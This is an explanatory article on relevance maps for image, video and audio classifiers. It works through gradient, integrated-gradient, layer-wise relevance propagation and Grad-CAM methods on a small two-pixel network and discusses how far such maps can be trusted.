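# Relevance maps for images, video and audio: how classifiers' inputs are scored and how far the scores can be trusted

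## What is a relevance map?

A relevance map is an array of scores, one for each part of an input, that indicates how much each part contributed to a classifier's output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "rooster", the relevance map holds a score for every pixel. Software usually draws the scores as a coloured layer over the photograph, so a person can check whether the strong colours fall on the bird or on the fence behind it. Relevance maps are also called heatmaps, attribution maps and saliency maps.

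People want such maps because a classifier's accuracy doesn't show how it reaches its answers. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that two models can classify equally well while relying on very different features. One may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a photographer's watermark that appears on most of the pictures of one animal.

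### Classifiers and what goes into them

A classifier is a function that takes an array of numbers and returns one number, called a class score or logit, for each class it can recognise. A standard final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Most relevance maps explain the class score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, write the score as f_c(x) for a class c and an input x, and an explanation of it is then a list of signed numbers, one for each number in x.

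For images, *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) defines a relevance map as a set of scores, one for each pixel position, computed from a trained model, an image and a class. Changing any of these three inputs can change the map. Each map therefore describes a single decision, and understanding how the model behaves in general requires many maps.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, is an array of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Maps usually merge the three, which leaves 50,176 scores. A video classifier takes a clip, a fixed number of frames, as one input, and sixteen colour frames of the same size make 2,408,448 values. Clip lengths vary a good deal. Of the three action-recognition models used in *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024), one takes 8 frames of 224 × 224 pixels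 and the other two take 80, or about 12 million values. Scoring so many pixels one by one is often impractical, so many methods score regions and give every pixel in a region the same score. Transformers and state-space models, two families of network that process their input as a sequence, group the input themselves by cutting it into tokens. These are small blocks such as a 16 × 16 image patch, a patch that extends over a few frames, or a patch of a spectrogram.

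A sound reaches a classifier as either a waveform or a spectrogram. A waveform is a list of air-pressure readings; ten seconds at 16,000 readings a second make 160,000 numbers. A spectrogram is a picture of the same sound, with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. The short-time Fourier transform produces it by cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows, for example 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and calculating how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each window. Each window becomes one column of the picture.

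Many audio systems then regroup the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which follows human hearing. People distinguish low pitches more finely than high ones, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. In a common version of the scale, the step from 100 to 200 hertz spans about 133 mels and the step from 4,000 to 4,100 hertz about 24. With 128 bands, ten seconds of sound become roughly 1,000 columns of 128 values. A map over the waveform can mark moments, while a map over the spectrogram can also mark pitches, so a reader can see whether the classifier relied on a bird call or on the lower-pitched traffic noise at the same moment.

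### Three questions behind the scores

Even when the model, input and class are fixed, the question "how much did this pixel count?" has several meanings, and researchers have developed methods based on three of them.

One thing a pixel's relevance score can measure is sensitivity, which is how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Software measures this by computing the gradient of the class score with a backward pass, which runs from the output back to the input. Samek and colleagues show why the result can be surprising, using a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score, so a sensitivity map marks the flowers even though they aren't evidence of a rooster. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the question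 behind such a map for a car detector as "what makes this image more/less a car?", rather than what makes it a car.

Decomposition divides the class score into shares. If the score is 10, the shares add up to 10, a property called conservation. Many methods instead divide the difference between the input's score and that of a baseline, which is reference content that represents the absence of information, such as a black or blurred image, silence or noise. Conservation is a weak guarantee because it fixes only the sum, which can be split over 50,176 pixels in endless ways.

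The scores also depend on the baseline, so two different sets of scores can both be correct for the same function and input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function f = x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1), where f = 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that follows the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, gives each feature ½ when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

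Removal methods score each part of the input by how much the class score drops when that part is removed. In the same product, setting either feature to 0 reduces the score from 1 to 0, so each feature gets 1 and the two removal scores add up to 2. Removal scores need not add up to the output. Because a network needs a number at every position, a pixel can't actually be taken out, so these methods use masking, which replaces part of the input with a baseline and records how the output changes. Gaya-Morey and colleagues list several baselines: black, grey, the average colour of the region, blur, and inpainting, where software fills the region with something that fits the surroundings. They used blur in their own experiments because patches of solid colour disturbed the video classifiers so much that the class was lost whichever region the patch covered. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) adds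 two further choices that every removal method involves: which output to measure (such as the probability of the true class or the model's error) and how to combine the results of many removals into one score per part.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free" method of attribution. On this view, a map is incomplete without its question and its baseline, just as a measurement is incomplete without a unit. That seems right, at least for anyone who wants to compare two maps.

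### Signs, classes and colours

Scores can carry a sign, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. Samek and colleagues give the example of a newsgroup message that a classifier had filed under medicine. In a signed map of the message, words such as "sickness" and "discomfort" were red, for evidence in favour, while "astronaut" and "Shuttle" were blue, for evidence against, because they point to the topic of space. A sensitivity map that uses only the size of the gradient cannot distinguish the two groups. Researchers who compare methods often discard the sign. Gaya-Morey and colleagues deleted all negative scores because some of their methods produce no negative scores, and Stefani and colleagues did the same for the only signed method in their study.

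A relevance map explains the model's output for one class. By default this is the class the model predicted, but a method can compute a map for any class, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". The map also depends on whether it explains the class's score or its probability. Probabilities add up to one, so a patch of snow that only lowers the score for "wolf" raises the probability of "husky" without changing the husky score.

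Relevance maps need a legend because the same colour can mean different things in different maps. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (Zhou and Kainz, 2018) describes maps in which red marks evidence for the prediction and blue marks evidence against it. In LIME, one of the methods that Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted to video, green marks evidence for the prediction and red marks evidence against it. Some occlusion maps colour each spot by how much confidence remains after a grey patch covers it, so the important regions appear in cold colours.

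Before drawing a map, software usually rescales the scores to fill the colour range by subtracting the smallest score from every score and dividing by the difference between the largest and smallest. The highest-scoring pixel then gets the strongest colour even if its score is tiny, so a map with scores from 0 to 0.02 looks the same as one with scores from 0 to 8 if the pattern is the same. When some scores are negative, rescaling also moves zero. If the scores run from −1 to 3, a pixel with a score of 0 lands a quarter of the way up the colour range and appears to have contributed to the result. Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe other display choices that change the impression a map gives, such as showing only the few strongest regions, or blending the colours into the picture, which makes green for relevance ambiguous over a green lawn.

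### Maps of where people look

In research on human vision, "saliency map" has the older meaning of a map showing where people look in a picture, or a prediction of where they will look. Researchers make one by using an eye tracker to record the points where the eyes rest, then smoothing these points into a density that gives longer rests more weight. Stefani and colleagues used such maps for bird photographs, which 25 people with no knowledge of ornithology had three seconds each to classify, and for 1,083 chest X-rays read by a single radiologist. These maps are made without a classifier, so they would be the same whichever network later processed the pictures.

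On the X-rays, Stefani and colleagues found no evidence that a classifier is better when its maps are closer to human gaze. They compared two versions of one transformer, one retrained throughout and one with nearly everything frozen except the final classification layer. The frozen version's maps were closer to the radiologist's gaze (0.65 against 0.48 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), but it was less accurate (73.83% against 81.31%). The comparison is limited because the gaze data come from one person and the test set has only 107 images, so the gap in accuracy amounts to eight X-rays.

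Disagreement with human gaze does not prove that something is wrong either. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, includes cases in which the model was right but its map was far from where people looked. In one, people looked at the players on a sports court, while the map marked the court's surface and its lines, which can be just as good a clue.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

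A map's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its plausibility. A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person, whatever the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction for language models and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

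Localisation measures plausibility by how well a map agrees with an annotated object, event or time interval. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes scores that count how many of the important pixels fall inside a region that a person has drawn around the object. However, a faithful map should score poorly if the classifier relies on a shortcut such as a watermark, because the map should then highlight the watermark instead of the object.

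A neater map can also be less faithful to what the classifier uses. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares maps from the related methods Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ for a classifier of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond. When the researchers masked everything outside the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, the classifier's confidence fell by 97.40% on average, so the neater maps had left out parts of the picture that the classifier used. Some of that fall probably comes from the size of the region alone, since a smaller region gives the classifier less to work with.

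### A network with two pixels

With a real network nobody knows in advance which pixels it used, which makes it hard to say which of two conflicting maps is right. A network small enough to work through by hand removes that difficulty. This one has two pixels, x1 and x2, two hidden units, h1 and h2, and a single class score f:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = h1 − h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. At the input x = (3, 1), the hidden units are h1 = 4 and h2 = 2, so f = 2.

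Different methods give different answers about which of the two pixels counted for more, even though every number in the network is known. The first pixel has the larger value and pushes both hidden units up. Since f subtracts one unit from the other, one could say that the pixel's effects cancel out, or that it contributed a lot both for and against the class. The second pixel has a small value and pushes the hidden units in opposite directions.

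## How does a backward pass score each pixel?

A linear classifier is easy to explain. Its class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, f = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b, so pixel i contributes w_i·x_i. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* starts from this case and treats the methods for deep networks as attempts to recover similar contributions.

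In a deep network, a pixel affects the score through many hidden units, so no single weight links the two. The image determines which of those units are active. A backward pass adds up the effects along all the routes in one sweep. Training software uses the same kind of pass to work out how to adjust the weights. To make a relevance map, the software leaves the weights unchanged and continues the pass back to the pixels.

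### The gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the class score near a given picture by a linear function:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) · d_i

Here d is a small change to the picture, and the derivatives ∂f/∂x_i serve as the weights. A colour picture has three derivatives per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value, so their maps don't show whether a derivative was positive or negative.

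In the two-pixel network, the backward pass starts with a 1 at the output. Multiplying it by the output weights gives +1 at h1 and −1 at h2. A ReLU passes the number back unchanged if its unit was on during the forward pass, and at (3, 1) both units were on. The first pixel feeds both units with weight 1, so its total is 1 − 1 = 0. The second pixel feeds h1 with weight 1 and h2 with weight −1, so its total is 1 + 1 = 2. The gradient is therefore (0, 2).

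The 0 is correct for small changes. Raising x1 from 3 to 3.1 raises both hidden units by 0.1 and leaves the score at 2. But setting x1 to 0 lowers the score to 1, because h2 switches off on the way down and no longer offsets the drop in h1. A gradient is the slope at one point, and the slope can change a short distance away.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a starker example with the one-pixel function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, even though x is the only input that could have raised the score.

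Gradient maps still contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a network trained only on image labels. They expected a map to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they extended the marked area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour before drawing the box. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training used localisation data.

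### Gradient times input, and SmoothGrad

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value gives the counterpart of w_i·x_i in a linear model. For the two-pixel network, the scores are (0 · 3, 2 · 1) = (0, 2), which add up to the class score. However, a pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. If the software codes black as 0, a cat's black fur gets no relevance, however much the classifier relies on it.

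Both kinds of map tend to look grainy, partly because each ReLU is either on or off, so the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, measured this on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The class scores hardly moved, but typically 176 of the 13.6 million ReLU units switched, and 2,785 max-pooling windows, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values, passed on a value from a different position. The gradient-times-input maps changed by a median of 1.5%, which is large for noise too faint to see.

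SmoothGrad reduces this graininess by averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the picture:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i (x + noise_k)

With a little noise, the two-pixel network still gives (0, 2), because no unit switches. With a standard deviation of 2 for each pixel, h1 is off in about 8% of the copies and h2 in about 24%, and the scores average about (0.16, 1.68). The first pixel now gets a small positive score because it affects the output in some of the copies. The scores therefore depend on the noise level. More noise produces a smoother map, but the map then describes a wider range of pictures around the original. SmoothGrad scores also don't add up to a fixed total.

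### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by collecting the gradient all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of pixel i as

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The software gradually changes the baseline into the picture, averages the pixel's derivative over all the intermediate images, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. For the one-pixel function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the change and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the pixel's change of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the score.

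This works for any number of pixels, because adding up a slope along a path gives the total rise:

Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It is conservation measured from the baseline's score.

For the two-pixel network with baseline (0, 0), every blend has the form (3α, α). Both hidden units stay on throughout, so the gradient stays at (0, 2) and the result is (3 · 0, 1 · 2) = (0, 2). This matches gradient times input because the network has no added constants, or biases. Without biases, dimming the picture dims every hidden unit in proportion, and none of them switches on or off. Real networks usually have biases, so the two methods differ.

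The map also depends on the baseline. Image software often subtracts the average brightness first, which makes black a negative number. If black is −1, the black baseline is (−1, −1), and its class score is also 0. On the way from there to (3, 1), h1 stays off for the first third of the path, where the gradient is (−1, 1), and then the gradient becomes (0, 2). The average gradient is therefore (−1/3, 5/3). Multiplying it by the changes in the pixels, 4 and 2, gives the map (−1.33, 3.33). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero. Both baselines meet that condition and both maps add up to 2, but the first pixel is neutral in the first map and counts against the class in the second.

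The case for integrated gradients rests partly on axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only methods based on a path from baseline to input satisfy a certain set of axioms, and that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable pixels alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

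Axioms of this kind don't settle every reasonable disagreement, though. One example is f = min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to the first pixel, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley method switches the pixels from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every order, so each pixel gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They have a stronger practical argument, which is that even a single order needs as many network runs as there are pixels, while integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

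### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score itself, f(x), working back from the output to the pixels one layer at a time. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) require the relevance in every layer to have the same total, so the pixel scores add up to f(x).

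The basic rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed in the forward pass. If unit i has the value x_i and feeds unit j through the weight w_ij, its contribution is z_ij = x_i·w_ij. With z_j for the sum of everything that enters unit j, the share that i receives from j is

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The relevance of i is the sum of the shares that it receives from all the units it feeds.

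In the two-pixel network, the output's relevance is 2. Hidden units h1 and h2 contributed 4 and −2 to the output, so those are their relevances. The pixels contributed 3 and 1 to h1, so they receive 3 and 1 from it. They contributed 3 and −1 to h2, so its relevance of −2 divides in that proportion, into −3 and 1. The first pixel's total is 3 − 3 = 0 and the second's is 1 + 1 = 2.

Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input on networks built from ReLU and max-pooling units. This time the match holds even with biases. When a ReLU is on, its output equals z_j, so dividing by z_j cancels an earlier multiplication by the same number. This leaves the pixel's value times the weights along each route.

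Bach and colleagues describe a rule that conserves relevance but misleads. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −3 to a score of 2. The rule divides the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, which gives the inputs 1.25 and 0.75. These still add up to 2, but the input that lowered the score now appears to support it.

The basic rule has a numerical problem as well. If a unit receives +100 and −99.9, then z_j is 0.1, and the shares become 1,000 and −999 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

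R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

With ε = 1, the same shares shrink to about 91 and −91. The constant also absorbs relevance. With ε = 1 in both layers of the two-pixel network, the map is about (0.27, 0.98), which adds up to 1.24 instead of 2.

The positive-weights rule, or z+ rule, avoids small denominators by ignoring every negative contribution. Writing z⁺ for a contribution when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

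R_i←j = (z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj) · R_j

In the two-pixel network, only h1 contributes positively to the output, so it receives the whole relevance of 2 and h2 receives nothing. The pixels contributed 3 and 1 to h1, so they receive ¾ and ¼ of its relevance, which makes the map (1.5, 0.5).

### Why the z+ rule reverses the ranking

Both (0, 2) and (1.5, 0.5) add up to the class score, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders because the two rules treat h2, which counts against the class, differently. The basic rule measures each pixel's net effect through both units. The first pixel gets 3 through h1 and −3 through h2, while the second gets a positive score through both, since it also lowers h2. The z+ rule drops h2 at the first step and credits the pixels only for their input to h1, the supporting unit. Most of that input came from the first pixel, so it scores higher.

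Sundararajan and colleagues raise an objection to LRP that applies here. They hold that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same maps, and they call this implementation invariance. The two-pixel network can be rewired without changing its output for any input:

f = ReLU(2·x2) − ReLU(−2·x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

At (3, 1), only the first of these four units is on, and only the second pixel feeds it. The z+ rule now gives (0, 2), although the function is the same. The objection does not apply to the basic rule on ReLU networks, because there the rule equals gradient times input, and a gradient depends only on the function.

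One defense of the z+ rule is that a map should describe the computation this particular network carried out. Bach and colleagues wanted the backward shares to mirror the signals of the forward pass, and the rewired network does compute its answer differently. This defense is reasonable for inspecting one network but weaker for comparing two, because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, training can produce different internal weights for the same function just because the starting weights differed.

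### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition justifies the z+ rule by applying a linear approximation to one hidden unit at a time. Zhou and Kainz give the formula as R_i = ∂f/∂x̃_i · (x_i − x̃_i), where x̃ is a root point, an input at which f is 0. Each input's share is the slope of f at the root with respect to that input, times the input's difference from its value at the root.

Bach and colleagues had considered root points for a whole network and found them hard to choose. A root close to the picture may look identical to it, in which case the difference between them explains nothing. A root on the line between the picture and an example of another class may not look like a natural image.

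Choosing a root is much easier for a single ReLU unit. For example, h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) equals 2 at (3, 1). Using (0, 0) as the root gives shares of 3 and −1, which is the result of the basic rule. The z+ rule comes from lowering only the inputs that push the unit up, all by the same fraction, until the unit reaches 0. Here x1 falls from 3 to 1, so the root is (1, 1) and the shares are 2 and 0. This root is closer to the actual input than (0, 0). It also contains no negative numbers, which suits the deeper layers, where the inputs are themselves ReLU outputs. This argument covers only single units, so it doesn't establish whether the shares still describe the network well after passing through many layers.

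### Combining rules

Researchers often use different rules at different depths. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues, 2023) uses the z+ rule in convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the dense layers near the output. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* describes four rules in one 19-layer network. It uses the basic rule at the top, the epsilon rule in the middle, and then the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions but keeps the negative ones. The fourth rule applies to the pixels and takes account of the lowest and highest values they can have.

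Such mixtures can also change the scores. With the basic rule at the output and the z+ rule below it, h1 receives 4 and h2 receives −2. h1 then passes 3 to the first pixel and 1 to the second, while h2 passes its whole −2 to the first pixel. The map becomes (1, 1), so the two pixels tie.

Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule with adjustable weights, α for positive contributions and β for negative ones, where α + β = 1:

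R_i←j = (α · z⁺_ij / z⁺_j + β · z⁻_ij / z⁻_j) · R_j

Here z⁻ stands for the negative contributions, and z⁺_j and z⁻_j are the positive and negative totals. For images of tissue samples, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses this rule in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule at the output.

Gibaru and Nyiri found that the usual implementation can change the total relevance. If a unit has no negative contributions, the second term is undefined and the software drops it, so the shares add up to α instead of 1. In the two-pixel network with α = 2 and β = −1, unit h1 has a relevance of 4 and no negative contributions, so it passes on 8. The final map is (2, 4), which adds up to three times the class score. Their correction gives all of such a unit's relevance to the inputs that contribute positively, and the map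 becomes (−1, 3), which adds up to the class score of 2.

The table collects these results with the cost of each method. A forward pass is one ordinary run of the network.

| Method | Map at (3, 1) | Total | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | not fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, n copies, noise of 2 | (0.16, 1.68) | not fixed | n | n |
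| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| Integrated gradients from (−1, −1) | (−1.33, 3.33) | 2 | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| LRP, basic rule | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 1 | (0.27, 0.98) | 1.24 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, z+ rule | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule above z+ rule | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = −1, corrected | (−1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

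The LRP passes need extra arithmetic to separate positive from negative contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the time per photograph for VGG-16 on a modest graphics card. The basic rule took 0.11 seconds, the z+ rule 0.16 and the corrected rule with α = 2 took 0.26.

### How the rules behave on real photographs

Gibaru and Nyiri used VGG-16 to compare the rules on 200 photographs, and added two new kinds of rule. The first sets α for each unit according to how active it is, so strongly active units pass more relevance to the inputs that excited them. The second, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, balances the flow of relevance across the whole network in repeated sweeps instead of dividing it unit by unit.

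The faithfulness score comes from blurring the picture patch by patch twice, once starting with the patches the map ranks highest and once with those it ranks lowest. The score is the difference between the two effects on the classifier. A random map scored −0.001.

| Rule | Share of class score left to biases | Share of negative relevance in map | Faithfulness | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
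| Basic | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| z+ | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.16 |
| α = 2, β = −1, corrected | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.26 |
| Activity-weighted | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 0.24 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 22 |
| Sinkhorn, rescaled, with negative evidence | 40% | 2% | 0.427 | 93 |

The two-pixel network doesn't show the effect of biases. They contribute to a unit just as its inputs do, so they receive relevance too. With the basic rule, biases received 92% of the class score on average, and the pixels received only 8%. The relevance still adds up to the class score, but a pixel map can't show most of it. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because its pixel scores alone add up to the difference between the class scores for the image and the baseline.

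The z+ rule looks much better than the basic rule on this test, and neither Sinkhorn version justifies its extra time. But when Gibaru and Nyiri made maps for both the predicted class and the runner-up, every rule except the basic one ranked the pixels almost identically for the two classes (rank correlation 1.00, against 0.76 for the basic rule). A z+ map of this network can therefore show what the classifier responded to, but it does little to explain why the classifier predicted one class rather than the other.

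Results on one architecture don't carry over to another either. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, hidden units can take negative values, and sometimes everything entering a unit is negative. The z+ rule then has nothing to divide by, and it lost a median of 45% of the class score. The corrected version lost none. The activity-weighted rule had the highest faithfulness of the rules tested, at 0.249 against 0.216 for the corrected z+ rule. The lead is modest, and the rule's inventors ran the test, using 200 photographs. The basic rule no longer matched gradient times input on this network and was more faithful, at 0.216 against 0.063.

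### Adding pixels up into regions

A person checking a map usually wants to know about an ear or a patch of background, and seldom about pixel 31,407. Conservation makes it possible to give a region M a score of its own by adding up its pixels:

R(M) = Σ_(i in M) R_i

If the regions cover the whole picture without overlapping, their scores and the biases' share add up to the class score, so each region's score can be read as a percentage of it. The scores in the maps of Simonyan and colleagues can't be added up this way, because the largest of three absolute derivatives isn't a share of the class score.

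Gibaru and Nyiri applied this to 200 photographs of cats and dogs, using the z+ rule on VGG-16. The head covered a median of 21% of the picture and received 42% of the class score. The body covered 26% and received 22%, the background covered 49% and received 18%, and the biases received 17%. Larger regions collect more relevance because they have more pixels, so they also compared relevance per unit of area. By that measure, the head had about 2.5 times as much as the body, and it had more than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs. They had excluded close-ups and pictures with the head cut off, so the figures describe photographs that clearly show both head and body.

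Gibaru and Nyiri could also trace which hidden channels carried a region's share, using one extra forward pass per region. Half of the head's share ran through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, and only three of the top ten channels for the head were also in the top ten for the body. These percentages depend on the rule. With the activity-weighted rule, the background's share rose from 18% to 23%, while the biases' share fell from 17% to 9%. They note that the numbers show how relevance is distributed and don't test what would happen if the channels were removed.

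The regions need to cover the whole input. In *Expresso-AI*, Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2026) added up relevance over parts of the face, such as the eyes and mouth, in a model that estimates the severity of depression from video. They discarded the relevance outside those parts and point out that the region scores therefore don't add up to the output. Adding a region for the rest of the input would restore the total and show how much of the prediction the named parts don't account for.

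A region's sum is misleading when positive and negative scores cancel. A patch whose positive scores total 50 and whose negative scores total −49 gets a score of 1, the same as a patch where one pixel scores 1 and the rest score 0. Yet the first patch may contain the strongest evidence in the picture, both for and against. With the basic rule on VGG-16, signs alternate from pixel to pixel, so the scores largely cancel within a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. This helps explain the rule's faithfulness score of 0.053, since the faithfulness test ranks patches by their sums.

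Reporting each region's positive and negative sums separately reveals this kind of cancellation, but not cancellation that happened earlier, inside the backward pass. The first pixel of the small network scores 0 under the basic rule because contributions of +3 and −3 were added at that pixel, and no later regrouping can recover them. The z+ rule prevents both kinds of cancellation by discarding the negative contributions, so a z+ region score of 1.5 doesn't show how much evidence in the same region counted against the class.

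## Why do some maps mark coarse regions instead of pixels?

A backward pass can stop before it reaches the pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM) and the methods derived from it stop at a late layer of the network, where they score the cells of a coarse grid. The software then enlarges the grid to cover the picture.

A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called channels, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Early channels respond to edges and colours on a fine grid. Later ones respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, on a coarser grid. Many networks shrink an image of 224 × 224 pixels to a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, expected the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise between capturing meaningful patterns and keeping their positions, since the fully connected layers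 that often follow it lose the positions.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that end in two simple steps. The network averages each channel over all positions, then adds up the averages with one weight per channel for each class. Both steps are sums, so their order can change. With the averaging factor included in the weights w_k, and A_k(i, j) for the value of channel k in cell (i, j), the class score is

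f = Σ_k w_k · Σ_(i,j) A_k(i, j) = Σ_(i,j) Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j)

The inner sum on the right is the CAM score of one cell. The cell scores add up to the class score, apart from any constant the network adds for the class, so CAM has the conservation property.

Most networks of the time ended differently, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace their last layers and retrain them, which usually cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Grad-CAM works on an existing network because it calculates the channel weights from gradients:

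1. Run the picture through the network and keep the channels of the chosen layer.
2. Run a backward pass from the class score to that layer, which gives a derivative for every cell of every channel.
3. Average the derivatives over the Z cells of each channel: α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_(i,j) ∂f/∂A_k(i, j).
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels up and replace negative results with 0: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k).
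5. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

In a network built for CAM, these weights equal CAM's own weights up to a constant factor.

For example, a layer might have two channels of 2 × 2 cells, A_1 = [[4, 0], [2, 0]] and A_2 = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], with weights 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is [[2, −1], [1, 0]], and setting negative values to zero gives [[2, 0], [1, 0]]. The top-left cell gets the strongest colour. The two cells on the right look the same, although the top one contained evidence against the class and the bottom one contained no evidence either way.

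Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because cells with negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. They found that keeping these values made localisation worse. Removing them also means that Grad-CAM scores don't add up to the class score.

### What one cell covers

A 7 × 7 map has 49 scores for 50,176 pixels. Each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so the map can't separate a bird's eye from the beak next to it. Enlarging the map usually blends the scores between cell centres, which makes the overlay smooth but adds no information. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found square blocks in the maps of three image classifiers and traced them to the borders of the enlarged cells.

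A sharp outline in such an overlay comes from a threshold. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the map's highest value, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. Changing the threshold moves the outline without changing the model or the scores.

A second map can add fine detail inside the region. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, and the result can show the stripes of a tiger cat. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the pixel-level maps looked nearly identical for "cat" and "dog", so most of the class-specific information comes from the coarse grid.

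A finer grid can improve localisation. Zhou and colleagues compared the original GoogLeNet, which ends in a 7 × 7 grid, with a shortened version ending in a 14 × 14 grid. CAM's localisation error over the five top-ranked classes fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the shortened network classified images slightly less accurately. On the original network, CAM was only slightly better than a pixel-level gradient map, which had an error of 50.6%.

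### Layer-CAM

Averaging the derivatives can assign relevance to the wrong cell. In the 2 × 2 example, the first channel's weight of 0.5 could be the average of the derivatives [[0, 0], [2, 0]]. A small change in the top-left cell would then have no effect on the class score, yet Grad-CAM gives that cell the highest relevance because it has a large value in a channel that affects the score through the bottom-left cell.

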